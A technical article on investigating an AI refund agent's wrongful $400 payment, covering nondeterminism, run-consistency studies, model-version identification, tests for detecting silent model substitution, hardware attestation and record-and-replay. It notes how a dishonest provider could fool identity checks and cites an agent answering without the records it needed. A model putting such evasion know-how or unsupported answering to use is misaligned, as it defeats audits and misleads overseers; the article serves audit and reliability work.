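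### How small chances add up

A small chance of divergence at each token becomes a large one over a long run. If every token has an independent chance *d* of differing, the chance that *n* tokens all match is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. With *d* = 0.1%, this falls to one half by about 693 tokens and to about 0.7% by 5,000.

The risk is uneven because most tokens are nearly certain and a few are close calls. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then again under load. Each answer was 512 tokens long. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched throughout. After the first mismatch, most pairs diverged almost immediately, because the model bases each new token on the ones before it. An agent that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning is likely to meet several close calls, though many will change only the wording.

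### Variation outside the model

An agent's behaviour can change even if the model always gives the same response to the same context. The table adapts three of Hydari and Iqbal's layers to the refund agent.

| Layer | What could change on a second run | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Context assembly | The agent's memory contains a new note about the customer | Send the saved context |
| Parsing and control | A slow reply triggers a retry | Use the same scaffolding and reproduce the delay |
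| Tools and outside data | The order record now shows a refund | Supply the recorded tool results |

Rerunning the agent on a later date could mislead the shop, even if nothing else had changed. Suppose the model did misread the order date as 1 March, and the scaffolding also gives it the current date. On 24 March, the order would seem to be 23 days old, within the 30-day limit. On 1 April, it would seem to be 31 days old, so the agent would refuse the refund despite making the same mistake. An investigator who ran the test that day might conclude that the fault was gone. Replay tools can avoid this problem by supplying the recorded date and tool results.

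Gruber and Hilgert saw similar variation in OpenClaw, although they held constant everything they could control. When they asked the agent for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task in its `cron` folder and sometimes edited the text file `HEARTBEAT.md`. Its choice depended on the context the model received. An examiner who looked only in the `cron` folder could wrongly conclude that nobody had asked for a reminder.

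OpenClaw's settings, stored credentials and folder layout were the same on every run, but the model's reasoning, its tool choices and the notes it wrote for itself varied. Gruber and Hilgert attribute the variation to sampling, differences in the assembled context, and outside services whose replies depend on when the agent calls them.

### How consistent agents are

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model attempted each task ten times at temperature 1, for 1,140 runs in total. The tools were simulated and always gave the same reply to the same request, so changes in outside data could not explain the differences between runs.

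Yagubyan compared the sequences of tool names in two runs by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other, dividing that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. The average score was 0.87. Agreement on arguments, the values the agent passes to a tool, averaged 0.69, and fewer than 5% of final messages matched word for word. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Vague requests lowered agreement on arguments to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clear requests.

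Agents that kept to the same sequence of tools succeeded more often, but differences in tool arguments did not predict failure. Yagubyan concludes that such differences are harmless, since many were only variations in search terms or phrasing. That would not hold for a refund agent, because a $40 refund and a $400 refund differ only in an argument to the same tool.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) looked at 8,000 runs and reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per task, compared with 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Accuracy was 82–87% on tasks where an agent used at most two sequences, and 41–65% where it used four or more. Part of this gap arose because agents behave both consistently and correctly on easy tasks. On hard tasks, agents that behaved consistently were wrong in 52 of 61 cases. The models in both studies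 date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be different for the agents of late 2026.

Agent runs can receive the same benchmark score despite taking different actions. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran two small open models on 50 tasks in a simulated hospital record system, five times each, and compared the orders the agents issued. At temperature 0.7, the larger model issued at least one order in 43 tasks, and in all 43 its orders differed between runs. In 26 of them, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28, the code, measurement or dose it recorded differed between runs. All five runs failed the benchmark in 22 of the 43 tasks.

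Both models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and the researchers had compressed them to four bits per weight, so stronger agents may vary much less between runs. No agent in the study passed a task on all five runs while changing the clinical content of its order. The results therefore show agents failing in different ways, but not how much a reliably successful agent varies.

### Identical text, actions or outcome

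Whether a run "repeats" depends on what has to match. For the refund, there are three possible standards:

| Standard | The second run meets it if | Why an investigator might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every token matches the original | To find faults in the software that runs the model |
| Identical actions | The agent calls the same tools in the same order with the same arguments | To check an account of how the agent reached the payment |
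| Identical outcome | The customer again receives $400 | To find out whether the harm could happen again |

A rerun can meet one standard for repetition and fail another. Two $200 refunds would produce the same outcome as one $400 refund through different actions, and the same $400 request would have a different outcome if the payment company rejected it. Bellibatlu and colleagues found a similar problem in their hospital system, where the agents sent some orders to the correct address on the record server and others to a general one. When the researchers sent the same order to both addresses, the server created it at the correct address and rejected it at the general one. The benchmark had returned success for both kinds of request, so the agents' own messages would not reveal the difference.

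*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures outcomes separately from the path an agent takes, and points out that compliance audits are harder when the sequence of actions varies between runs. A refund agent might reach the right decision every time but check the customer's eligibility on only some runs, which would give an auditor good reason to object.

For agents that sample their tokens, Joshi and colleagues propose another goal, distributional reproducibility. Repeated runs should produce the same results in the same proportions, even if no individual run repeats. For example, if two laboratories tested the refund agent separately and both found that it pays in about 30% of runs, they would have reproduced its behaviour.

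### What a single repeatable answer can hide

Joshi and colleagues argue that identical text should not be the default goal. A model assigns probabilities to many possible responses, and a test that always takes the most likely token shows only one of them. In their safety tests, this method underestimated the risk of rare, dangerous responses, which appeared when they sampled repeatedly and varied the prompts.

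Suppose the refund agent, at its normal temperature, wrongly pays 2% of customers who ask after the deadline, or about 200 in every 10,000. At temperature zero, it might refuse the test customer every time and appear safe. Reusing one seed can also hide these errors because, as Bellibatlu and colleagues observe, five runs with the same seed are one random draw repeated.

This is a strong argument against testing an agent with a single run, but a weaker one against removing rounding noise. Joshi and colleagues changed the prompts as well as the sampling, so randomness may not explain all the extra failures they found. They also accept that identical text is valuable for debugging and some audits. With SGLang, an investigator can run an agent several hundred times with a different seed each time, then repeat any run that goes wrong by using its seed again.

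The number of runs matters more than whether each one can be repeated. If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in five independent runs. The shop would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

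## Establishing which model version answered

The shop could learn about the $400 payment from 149 runs of the refund agent only if those runs used the model that approved it. The shop's code refers to the model by an alias, so on 24 March the shop needs to find out which version that alias pointed to three weeks earlier.

### What a model name guarantees

Providers offer several kinds of identifier, and each fixes something different.

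| Identifier | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | A model family or product | Which version answers today |
| Pinned version | One fixed set of weights | The software around the weights |
| Response identifier | One reply, which the provider may be able to look up in its own logs | The version, unless the provider shares those logs |
| Configuration fingerprint | The provider's code for the setup that produced a reply | What the code covers, if the provider has not published it |

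An alias and a pinned version can look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated version of that model, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. Anthropic typically points an alias to a new version within a week of its release. It dropped dates from model names with the 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a pinned version. An investigator who treated every undated name as an alias would misread logs from the newer models.

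Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. It may still change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and it says such an update is the most likely cause when a previously stable ID starts behaving differently. A pinned name in the shop's log would therefore identify the weights, but a new classifier could still have affected what the agent did.

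Product names are less precise because they can stay the same when the model or its system prompt changes. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and its API on 28 May 2026 and kept the name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also list a January change to the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality. An incident report that gives only the product name could refer to the model before or after such an update.

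### Changes behind a pinned name

OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` is the most detailed identifier of this kind that Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) could find in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. OpenAI describes it as identifying the configuration that served a request. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, always from the same account, at temperature zero and with the same seed, and collected 11,600 fingerprints for each name.

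| Requested name | Type | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4.1` | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | Pinned | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4o` | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | Pinned | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | Pinned | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | Pinned | 77 | 14.8% |

Since nothing on the customer's side had changed, Ristea and Mavroudis attribute the variation to OpenAI's systems. They call an identifier referentially stable across a given set of times, users and places if it refers to the same configuration in all of them. Even the pinned names did not meet that standard, so a safety audit of `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` in March could concern a different configuration from the one that answered a customer in May.

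The survey counted configurations and did not measure whether the replies changed. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a move to other hardware might produce a new one with little effect on the text, so 129 fingerprints do not necessarily mean 129 different behaviours. Behaviour can still change under one model name, as GPT-4o's did in April 2025.

The fingerprints can still help trace an alias to a dated version. `gpt-4o` shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and none with the other two dated versions, which fits OpenAI's documentation of which version the alias pointed to. An operator that had logged only the alias and the fingerprint could work out the likely version from a fingerprint survey done in the same weeks. This will become harder because OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint field and its newer Responses API does not return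 it.

### Tracking log probabilities

Outsiders can also look for changes in the replies themselves. Some providers return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, obtained them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. An endpoint here is one provider's service for one model.

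Their test sends the letter "x" and asks for a single token in reply. Numerical noise makes the log probabilities vary from request to request, so the test compares averages from two periods:

*S* = (1/*m*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *m* is the number of different tokens that appeared, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later periods. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.60 and another's from −1.20 to −1.00, *S* is 0.15. To test whether noise could explain a difference that large, the program repeatedly shuffles all the samples into two random groups. If the random groups rarely differ by as much as the two periods do, it reports a change.

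In experiments on altered copies of small open models, the test could detect a single step of further training. The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This does not contradict the fingerprint survey, because the survey covered a later period and the researchers had set a high threshold to avoid false alarms.

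The researchers had no independent record of real changes to check their results against. When they asked providers about some earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details. The test cannot distinguish new weights from new serving software, so an investigator who detects a change may have no way to learn what it was if the provider does not explain it.

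### Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a test for providers that return only text. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the model's most likely first token.

At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a slight change to the model. A border input is a prompt whose most likely first tokens are tied, so noise on the server determines which one appears, and repeated requests produce a mixture. A slight change to the model can break the tie, so that repeated requests all produce the same token.

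To find border inputs, the program sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produced more than one answer. It then samples each remaining prompt 50 times to record a baseline. On later checks, it sends five of these prompts three times each and measures how much the mixture of tokens differs from the baseline.

Sampling one prompt only a few times can produce false alarms. Suppose an unchanged model picks between two tokens with equal probability. Three later samples will all give the same token 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time, and the missing token would wrongly suggest that the model had changed. With ten samples, this happens only 0.2% of the time. The researchers found it more efficient to average over several prompts than to sample one prompt many times.

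They found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

### Comparing replies with the claimed model

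Both of those tests compare an endpoint with its own earlier behavior. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead compares an endpoint with the model its provider claims to serve, which requires that model's weights but no earlier baseline. The test is designed to detect providers that quietly send some requests to a cheaper model.

The auditor collects about 200 replies and runs the claimed model over each one to calculate how surprising its tokens are:

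*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

A token's surprise, *s*ₜ, is the negative logarithm of its probability. *H*ₜ and *σ*ₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise at that point under the model's own probabilities. A high *z* means the claimed model would have been unlikely to write the reply.

Honest providers also produce unusual text, because they choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts. These choices tend to shift every reply in the same direction. The program therefore finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the replies whose *z* is still above 3. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold by simulating 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, and in the experiments it was between five and eight replies out of 200.

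The test was worst at detecting substitution by the previous release of the same model. When Qwen3.6-27B supplied a tenth of the short replies from an endpoint advertised as Qwen3.8-27B, the test detected the substitution 33% or 42% of the time, depending on who hosted the older model. For long replies from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with a quarter of the replies replaced. This weakness matters for incident work because an alias often moves between successive releases of one model.

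For closed models, an auditor can compare an endpoint's answers with answers saved earlier from the official API. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure numerical facts. It keeps those that the official model answers consistently, even if wrongly, because other models are less likely to give the same answers. The auditor then checks whether the endpoint's answers differ from the saved ones more often than the official model's own repeated answers do.

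The table compares the four tests. AUC is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A test's false-alarm rate also depends on the threshold chosen, so AUC alone doesn't determine it. A lower threshold catches more changes but raises more false alarms.

| Test | What the outsider needs | Detection | False alarms | Cost |
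|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities and an earlier baseline | AUC 0.915 | Depends on the threshold | $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices |
| B3IT | Text and an earlier baseline | AUC 0.9 | Depends on the threshold | $2.20 a year on the same terms |
| API-TAIL | Text and the claimed model's weights | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with a tenth of replies replaced | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints | Under $0.16 and two to eight minutes of GPU time per audit |
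| KBF | Text and answers saved from the official API | 155 of 155 substitutions | 0 of 16 | About $0.67 per audit of GPT-6 Astra |

KBF was tested on only 16 honest cases, so its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 17%. The first two AUC figures come from copies of small models that the researchers altered themselves, so results on large commercial models may differ.

### Why monitoring cannot settle one past request

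If the shop starts monitoring on 24 March, every new sample will come from whatever model answers now. B3IT's error formula shows why taking more samples at that point does not help. If the old model alternated between *k* tokens and the new one always gives one of them, the chance of missing the change is at most 1/*k*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of samples from before the change, which nobody can collect afterwards.

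Monitoring since February would have been more useful. Detecting a change around 10 March would support the provider's account of when the alias moved, and detecting none earlier would suggest that the model had been stable until then. The results would still not identify the model that handled the refund. Suppose the provider was trying the newer model on 2% of requests. If it routed each request independently, a monitor that sent 15 requests on 3 March would have had a 74% chance of missing the newer model.

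An investigator could in principle use API-TAIL on old logs. If the shop had used an open model and saved 200 conversations from that day, the investigator could score the replies against the published weights. The result would apply to the batch as a whole, and one reply from another model could not exceed the threshold by itself.

A provider could also hide a model change by recognising the test prompts and tuning the new model to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly, but they regard such tests as a way to notice accidental changes, not as proof of a model's identity when the provider is determined to deceive.

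### Hardware attestation

Stronger evidence about a single reply has to exist from the moment the model answers. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how a provider could create it by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that shields the program inside from the rest of the machine:

1. When the server starts, the protected environment records hashes of the weights and the serving configuration.
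2. The hardware issues a signed report that links those hashes to a signing key.
3. The protected program signs each reply with that key.
4. The customer keeps the reply, its signature and the report.

If the shop had these for 3 March, an investigator could check them after the provider had replaced the model. Any change to the recorded configuration would have produced a different report. The hash should be of the file the server loaded because, as Liu and Tsai stress, a signature on the original weights does not cover a quantized copy.

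The shop would still have to trust the chip manufacturer's master keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from timing or power use (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Attestation also ties a provider to particular GPUs, and Song notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, AI services do not yet have the key-management systems needed for large-scale use.

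Even a sound report covers only what runs inside the protected environment. If a filter outside that environment altered the request, the hashes would not show it. They also would not explain the refund, because a correctly attested model can still misread a date.

### Recomputing a logged reply

A verifier who has the model can test whether a logged reply is consistent with it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the model's weights, the context, the sampling settings and the original seed. The verifier runs the whole conversation, including the reply, through the model and works out which token the model would have chosen at each position. This is faster than generating the reply again because the model can process all the positions at once.

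More than 98% of tokens matched in the experiments. Where a token differs, the verifier measures how far the logged token's score fell below that of the highest-scoring token. Noise usually swaps tokens that were nearly tied, so the gap is small, but a different model sometimes produces a token with a large gap. Averaging these gaps over 300 tokens distinguished a model from a copy compressed to four bits per weight, with an AUC above 0.999.

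Unlike the monitoring tests, this test could help with a single past run if the run was long enough. The agent's reasoning before the refund may have been several hundred tokens long. The shop could not do the test itself because it has neither the weights nor the seed, and it may not have the full reasoning. The provider could do it if it had logged the seed and kept the model.

A good match would not rule out other explanations. Small differences can be hard to detect. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues struggled to distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the provider and verifier used different GPUs. Two closely related versions might both fit a short reply. The result also depends on the log being genuine, since anyone with the model could invent a context and generate a reply to match it.

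Providers can make the check faster by saving compressed records of the model's internal values, called activation fingerprints. With these, the researchers needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit copy. A dishonest provider could defeat the check by generating the text some other way and then running the claimed model over it to obtain valid fingerprints, because the fingerprints show that the text and the internal values are consistent but not that the model generated the text.

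*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes how a provider could prepare for a later audit while keeping its model's weights secret. The provider publishes a hash of the model and sends a commitment with each reply, a short code that prevents it from later changing its record of the token scores. It also stores the scores, which take about one kilobyte per token, or five megabytes for a 5,000-token run. A customer such as the shop would need to request an audit before the provider deletes them.

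Song's system goes further and produces a cryptographic proof for each reply, which anyone can check without seeing the weights or hidden prompts. Generating a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds of GPU time. Under the default thresholds, a provider could also skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth makes proving take about 6.6 times as much computation. These settings suit a customer who suspects a provider of running a cheaper model, but they are a poor fit for the refund, where a single altered token could have changed the decision.

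### Running a retired version

Investigators may still be able to query a version once they have identified it. If the shop had logged the name `support-model-2026-01-20`, it could request that version after the alias moved, for as long as the provider kept it running.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Preview models may get only two weeks. The company's schedule does not always match these periods. For example, it announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions on 14 January 2027, three months later. Shutting down a model also removes any versions that customers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on their own data.

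Retirement dates can also differ between products. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it in the API. Someone investigating a ChatGPT conversation could still query the model through the API after that date, though without ChatGPT's system prompt and memory.

After a model shutdown, an investigator depends on the provider for access to the model. Some OpenAI customers may be able to keep access by arranging dedicated capacity. Anthropic has committed to preserving model weights, but OpenAI's retirement policy, which covers notice and replacements, contains no similar commitment.

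Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how much access to the old model matters. In it, a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The regulator can save only transcripts and reported version names, then learns that the provider has updated the model. The regulator reaches a low-confidence conclusion about the cause, whereas the provider can reach a high-confidence one by examining the old weights and training data.

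An operator that expects a dispute should therefore send the saved context to the old version many times while that version is still available, and keep every reply. The operator should also ask the provider in writing to preserve the weights, serving software and settings. Tests run soon after the incident are better evidence than tests run near the shutdown date, because the provider may have changed its classifiers or sampling software in between.

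## Replaying a recorded run

Replay means repeating a recorded run with some or all of its inputs supplied from the record. Sending a saved context to the old model tests only one response, but the refund agent made several, with tool calls in between. The order database and payment system have changed since 3 March, so to repeat the whole sequence, an investigator needs a way to return the results those systems gave that day.

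### Record and replay in ordinary software

Programmers developed this method for bugs that are hard to reproduce. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a tool that began at Mozilla. A processor mostly produces the same results when it runs the same instructions on the same data, so if rr saves everything that enters a program from outside, it can rerun the program with the same inputs.

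When a program asks the operating system to read a file, rr saves the data that comes back. During replay, it skips the request and copies the saved data into the program's memory. It also records when outside events interrupted the program. For programs that do little work in parallel, recording and replay each took less than twice the normal running time. O'Callahan and colleagues list forensic analysis of failures in deployed systems as one possible use.

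Durable workflow engines, which let long-running programs survive crashes, use a similar method. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* describes a pizza shop's program that measures the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and sends a bill. Temporal saves the result of each outside task in a history. If the machine crashes, another machine runs the code from the beginning, using the saved results instead of repeating finished tasks. The program continues live when it reaches the end of the history.

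This kind of replay works only if the code makes the same requests in the same order as in the original run. Temporal describes a reporting program that picks a random number and waits four hours if the number is at least 50. It draws 84 on the first run and waits. On replay it draws 14 and skips the wait, so its next request doesn't match the history and the replay can't continue. Temporal avoids this by running anything that can vary, including calls to language models, as an outside task whose result it saves.

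According to Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes*, replaying a saved history against incompatible code raises an error. The shop could use a similar check to test whether the scaffolding it recovered from its archive fits the run of 3 March.

### The procedure for an agent

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, applies rr's approach to agents by treating the model call as the one input that a replay cannot recompute. The recorder saves the model's response, and the ordinary code around the model runs again. For the refund, the procedure would be:

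1. The investigator starts the scaffolding from commit `e07b2d1` with the settings, memory and date in the version record.
2. The scaffolding assembles the first context and sends it. The replay program intercepts the request, checks it against the recorded one and returns the saved response, which is a call to look up the order.
3. The scaffolding makes that call. The replay program returns the order as the tool reported it on 3 March, including the date "03/01/2026".
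4. When the scaffolding requests the $400 refund, the replay program returns the saved confirmation, and no money moves.
5. If a request differs from the recorded one, the replay program reports the first difference.

Replay programs intercept these requests in different places. Some require developers to mark each function that calls a model or tool, and any function they forget to mark runs live during a replay. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) instead describes a system that records network traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the outside world. Replays run with no outbound network access, and all 250 in Mudasiru's tests were faithful to their recordings. A network recorder would still need another way to capture inputs that never cross the network, such as the machine's clock.

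### Four modes and what each can establish

An investigator can take everything from the record, or let the model, the tools or both answer again.

| Mode | Model replies | Tool replies | What it can establish for the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Not run | Not run | What the agent read, wrote and did, as far as the recorder saved it |
| Full replay | Recorded | Recorded | Whether the scaffolding turns the recorded replies into the recorded contexts and calls |
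| Model rerun | Live | Recorded | How often the model pays when it gets the same information |
| Live rerun | Live | Live | What the agent does now, with today's data and tools |

The shop could still read the record and run a full replay after its provider retired the old model, because neither requires that model. Full replay could show that the scaffolding had dropped the message in which the customer mentioned the delivery date. It can't show whether the refund was likely, because it reuses the recorded decision every time. Twenty full replays would all end in a $400 refund, even if the model would have refused on most other attempts.

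The shop can use a model rerun to measure how likely the payment was, if it can still access the right model version. A live rerun is weak evidence of what happened because sampling, rounding and outside data vary, but it is the only mode that tests the whole system customers are using now.

One live rerun is weak evidence of whether a fault has gone. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took 54 successful runs by teams of agents on web tasks and ran each task three more times with the same configuration. Of the 162 new attempts, 85 failed. In another case, the agents had failed to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. In a rerun, they gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged that they were relying on general historical patterns, and they still had not obtained the weather records they needed.

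### What NovaFabric guarantees

The names of replay modes can mislead. NovaFabric, the open-source recorder, has five, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili defines what each does:

| NovaFabric mode | Runs the agent's code again? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | No | Opens the record for inspection |
| Semantic | No | Scores how similar the wording of recorded responses is |
| Exact | No | Checks whether the run is eligible for exact repetition |
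| Mocked | Yes | Supplies recorded model replies and tool results |
| Intervention (experimental) | Yes | Does the same after changing one recorded event |

A report that a run "passed exact replay" would therefore mean that the run had a fixed software environment and a seed for every model call. NovaFabric would not have run anything, and it does not promise that calls to hosted models will repeat exactly.

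Mocked mode is a form of full replay. It stops with an error if the agent makes a model call with no recorded response, if a tool call does not match the recording, or if a recorded response remains unused at the end. The last check catches skipped steps, which produce no unexpected request. An operator can choose a permissive setting that records mismatches and continues, but some unsupported model calls then go to the real provider.

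Mocked mode can supply results from MCP tools and, experimentally, from other tools that developers have connected to the recorder. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns on the November 2026 release page that all remaining tools run live. Recordings made at lower levels of detail may contain only hashes of some tool results, and NovaFabric can't recover the results from the hashes. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet repeated the project's published evaluation with the current tool replay, so the guarantees for tool replay rest on its design and the project's own software tests.

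### Replaying up to a cut point

An investigator may want to replay a run with only some of its calls live. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a recorder that can supply some calls from the record and run the others with new code. Chawla and Koul use this method, which they call cut-point replay, to test whether a fix would have stopped a recorded incident.

In one Chronicle example, an agent handling a request for a trade of about $1,000 treats the dollar amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chronicle supplies the model's recorded first response, then runs the trading tool and the rest of the agent live. The original tool makes the sale, so the test fails. A repaired tool with a limit blocks the sale, and the test passes. If Chronicle had also supplied the tool's recorded reply, the repaired code would never have run and the test would still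 have failed.

Chawla and Koul got the expected results on all six of their incidents, including a refund whose amount came from the order number. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests detected 51 of these, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. Another 110 were undetectable from these recordings, mostly because a single recorded input runs only part of a tool's code. Recording took about 23 microseconds per call, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

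The six agents used simulated models that always gave the same answer, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together. Their results show that the mechanism works, but not how well it would work with a real model, whose answers vary. Chronicle counts how many times the agent makes each kind of call, so it can miss a change in the order of calls. It also does not yet handle parallel tool calls.

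Luan and colleagues tested a similar method with a real model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their system, SymTrace, replays a run up to the step where human reviewers located the failure, then lets the agents continue live. Across 536 failed runs, the same failure recurred in 80.78% of these replays, compared with 67.97% of complete reruns.

SymTrace's advantage over a complete rerun was larger when it replayed more of the recorded run. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when SymTrace replayed only two or three events, as it did in 71% of cases, and about 26 points when it replayed nine or more. Another language model judged whether two failures were the same. A check of 72 of its judgements found five errors, all cases where it missed a match. For the refund, the shop could replay everything up to the point where the agent received the order, then run the old model many times from there.

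### How often a rerun departs from the recording

A model's tool calls can vary between runs even when its decision stays the same. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a harness, a program for running and comparing agents, and uses it to analyse 2,957 runs on invented financial cases. On data-repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case with a negative trade price, the agent quarantined the data in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a human in only one.

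If the harness could not read a decision in the agent's answer, it filled in a default, and these older records do not distinguish defaults from real decisions. They also do not reliably include the inputs and results of tool calls.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) fixed both problems for a new experiment in July 2026. Two models each attempted 100 cases three times, using simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same request. The percentages below show the average share of a case's runs that matched its most common result. With three runs per case, the lowest possible score is 33%.

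| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

If one of these runs had been the recording of an incident, many reruns would have reached the same decision but made a call that was not in the recording.

Agreement between runs also does not show that their records are complete. In a separate test, Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs, using the same rule each time, and the damaged records still agreed perfectly with one another. Comparing them with a log kept separately by the program that ran the tools revealed every deletion.

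### Calls that the recording does not contain

Suppose the agent looked up the order on 3 March and then paid. When the model is rerun, the agent looks up the parcel's delivery date first. The recording has no delivery date to return because the agent never looked it up in the original run.

An unmatched call during a full replay usually means that the investigator has the wrong code or an incomplete record, so the replay should stop. But during a model rerun, the call may be part of the behaviour under study. Khatchadourian notes in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a fixed list of saved replies is not enough for an agent that can make different calls, and that the experimenter needs an explicit rule for unmatched ones.

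The rule should first define what counts as a match. Exact matching can reject harmless differences. In one *DFAH-Bench* case, Claude Sonnet 5 worded its reason differently each time it escalated the same problem to a human. But small differences can also matter. In one run of that case, the model searched past repairs for `missing cusip ticker corporate_actions` and found nothing. In the other two runs, it searched for `missing_cusip_ticker_lookup` and found a summary of 50 earlier cases. A replay program that treated the two searches as equivalent would have given the agent evidence it had not found.

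If no recorded reply fits, the investigator has four main options:

| Remedy | What the agent receives | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Nothing | The completed runs are the ones most like the original |
| Return an error | A message that the tool failed | The test measures how the agent handles a failure that never happened |
| Use a restored copy | A reply from the old tool and data, in isolation | The copy may be incomplete or come from the wrong moment |
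| Simulate a reply | An answer written by a person, a program or another model | The answer may be tidier than a real one or omit the detail that mattered |

Ignoring stopped runs can badly distort an estimate. Suppose the shop reruns the model 100 times. In 60 runs the agent makes only recorded calls, and it pays in 54 of them. The other 40 runs stop because the agent asks for the delivery date, which isn't in the recording. Given a true answer, it would have paid in only 10 of those. The real rate is therefore 64%, but the shop would calculate 90% (54 out of 60) if it ignored the stopped runs. It should report all 40 and, since each could have ended either way, give the rate as between 54% and 94%.

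Returning an error would let the 40 runs finish, but the measured rate would depend on how the agent handles errors. It would be 54% if the agent always referred the customer to an employee and 94% if it always paid anyway.

A simulated reply can remove the suspected cause. Someone writing a stand-in for the order tool might write "3 January 2026", leaving the agent no ambiguous date to misread. *The Integration Test Mirage* (tianpan.co, 2026), a blog post about testing agents, argues more generally that simulated tool replies are too perfect. Simulated runs are therefore better for finding possible explanations than for estimating rates.

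A restored copy is usually the best remedy if the shop has the old data and version 4 of the refund tool. It can return results for queries that nobody made on 3 March. However, a backup from the previous night would lack any delivery update from that morning, and the shop can't restore a courier's website. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered the original request but returned a "too many requests" error to the replayed one.

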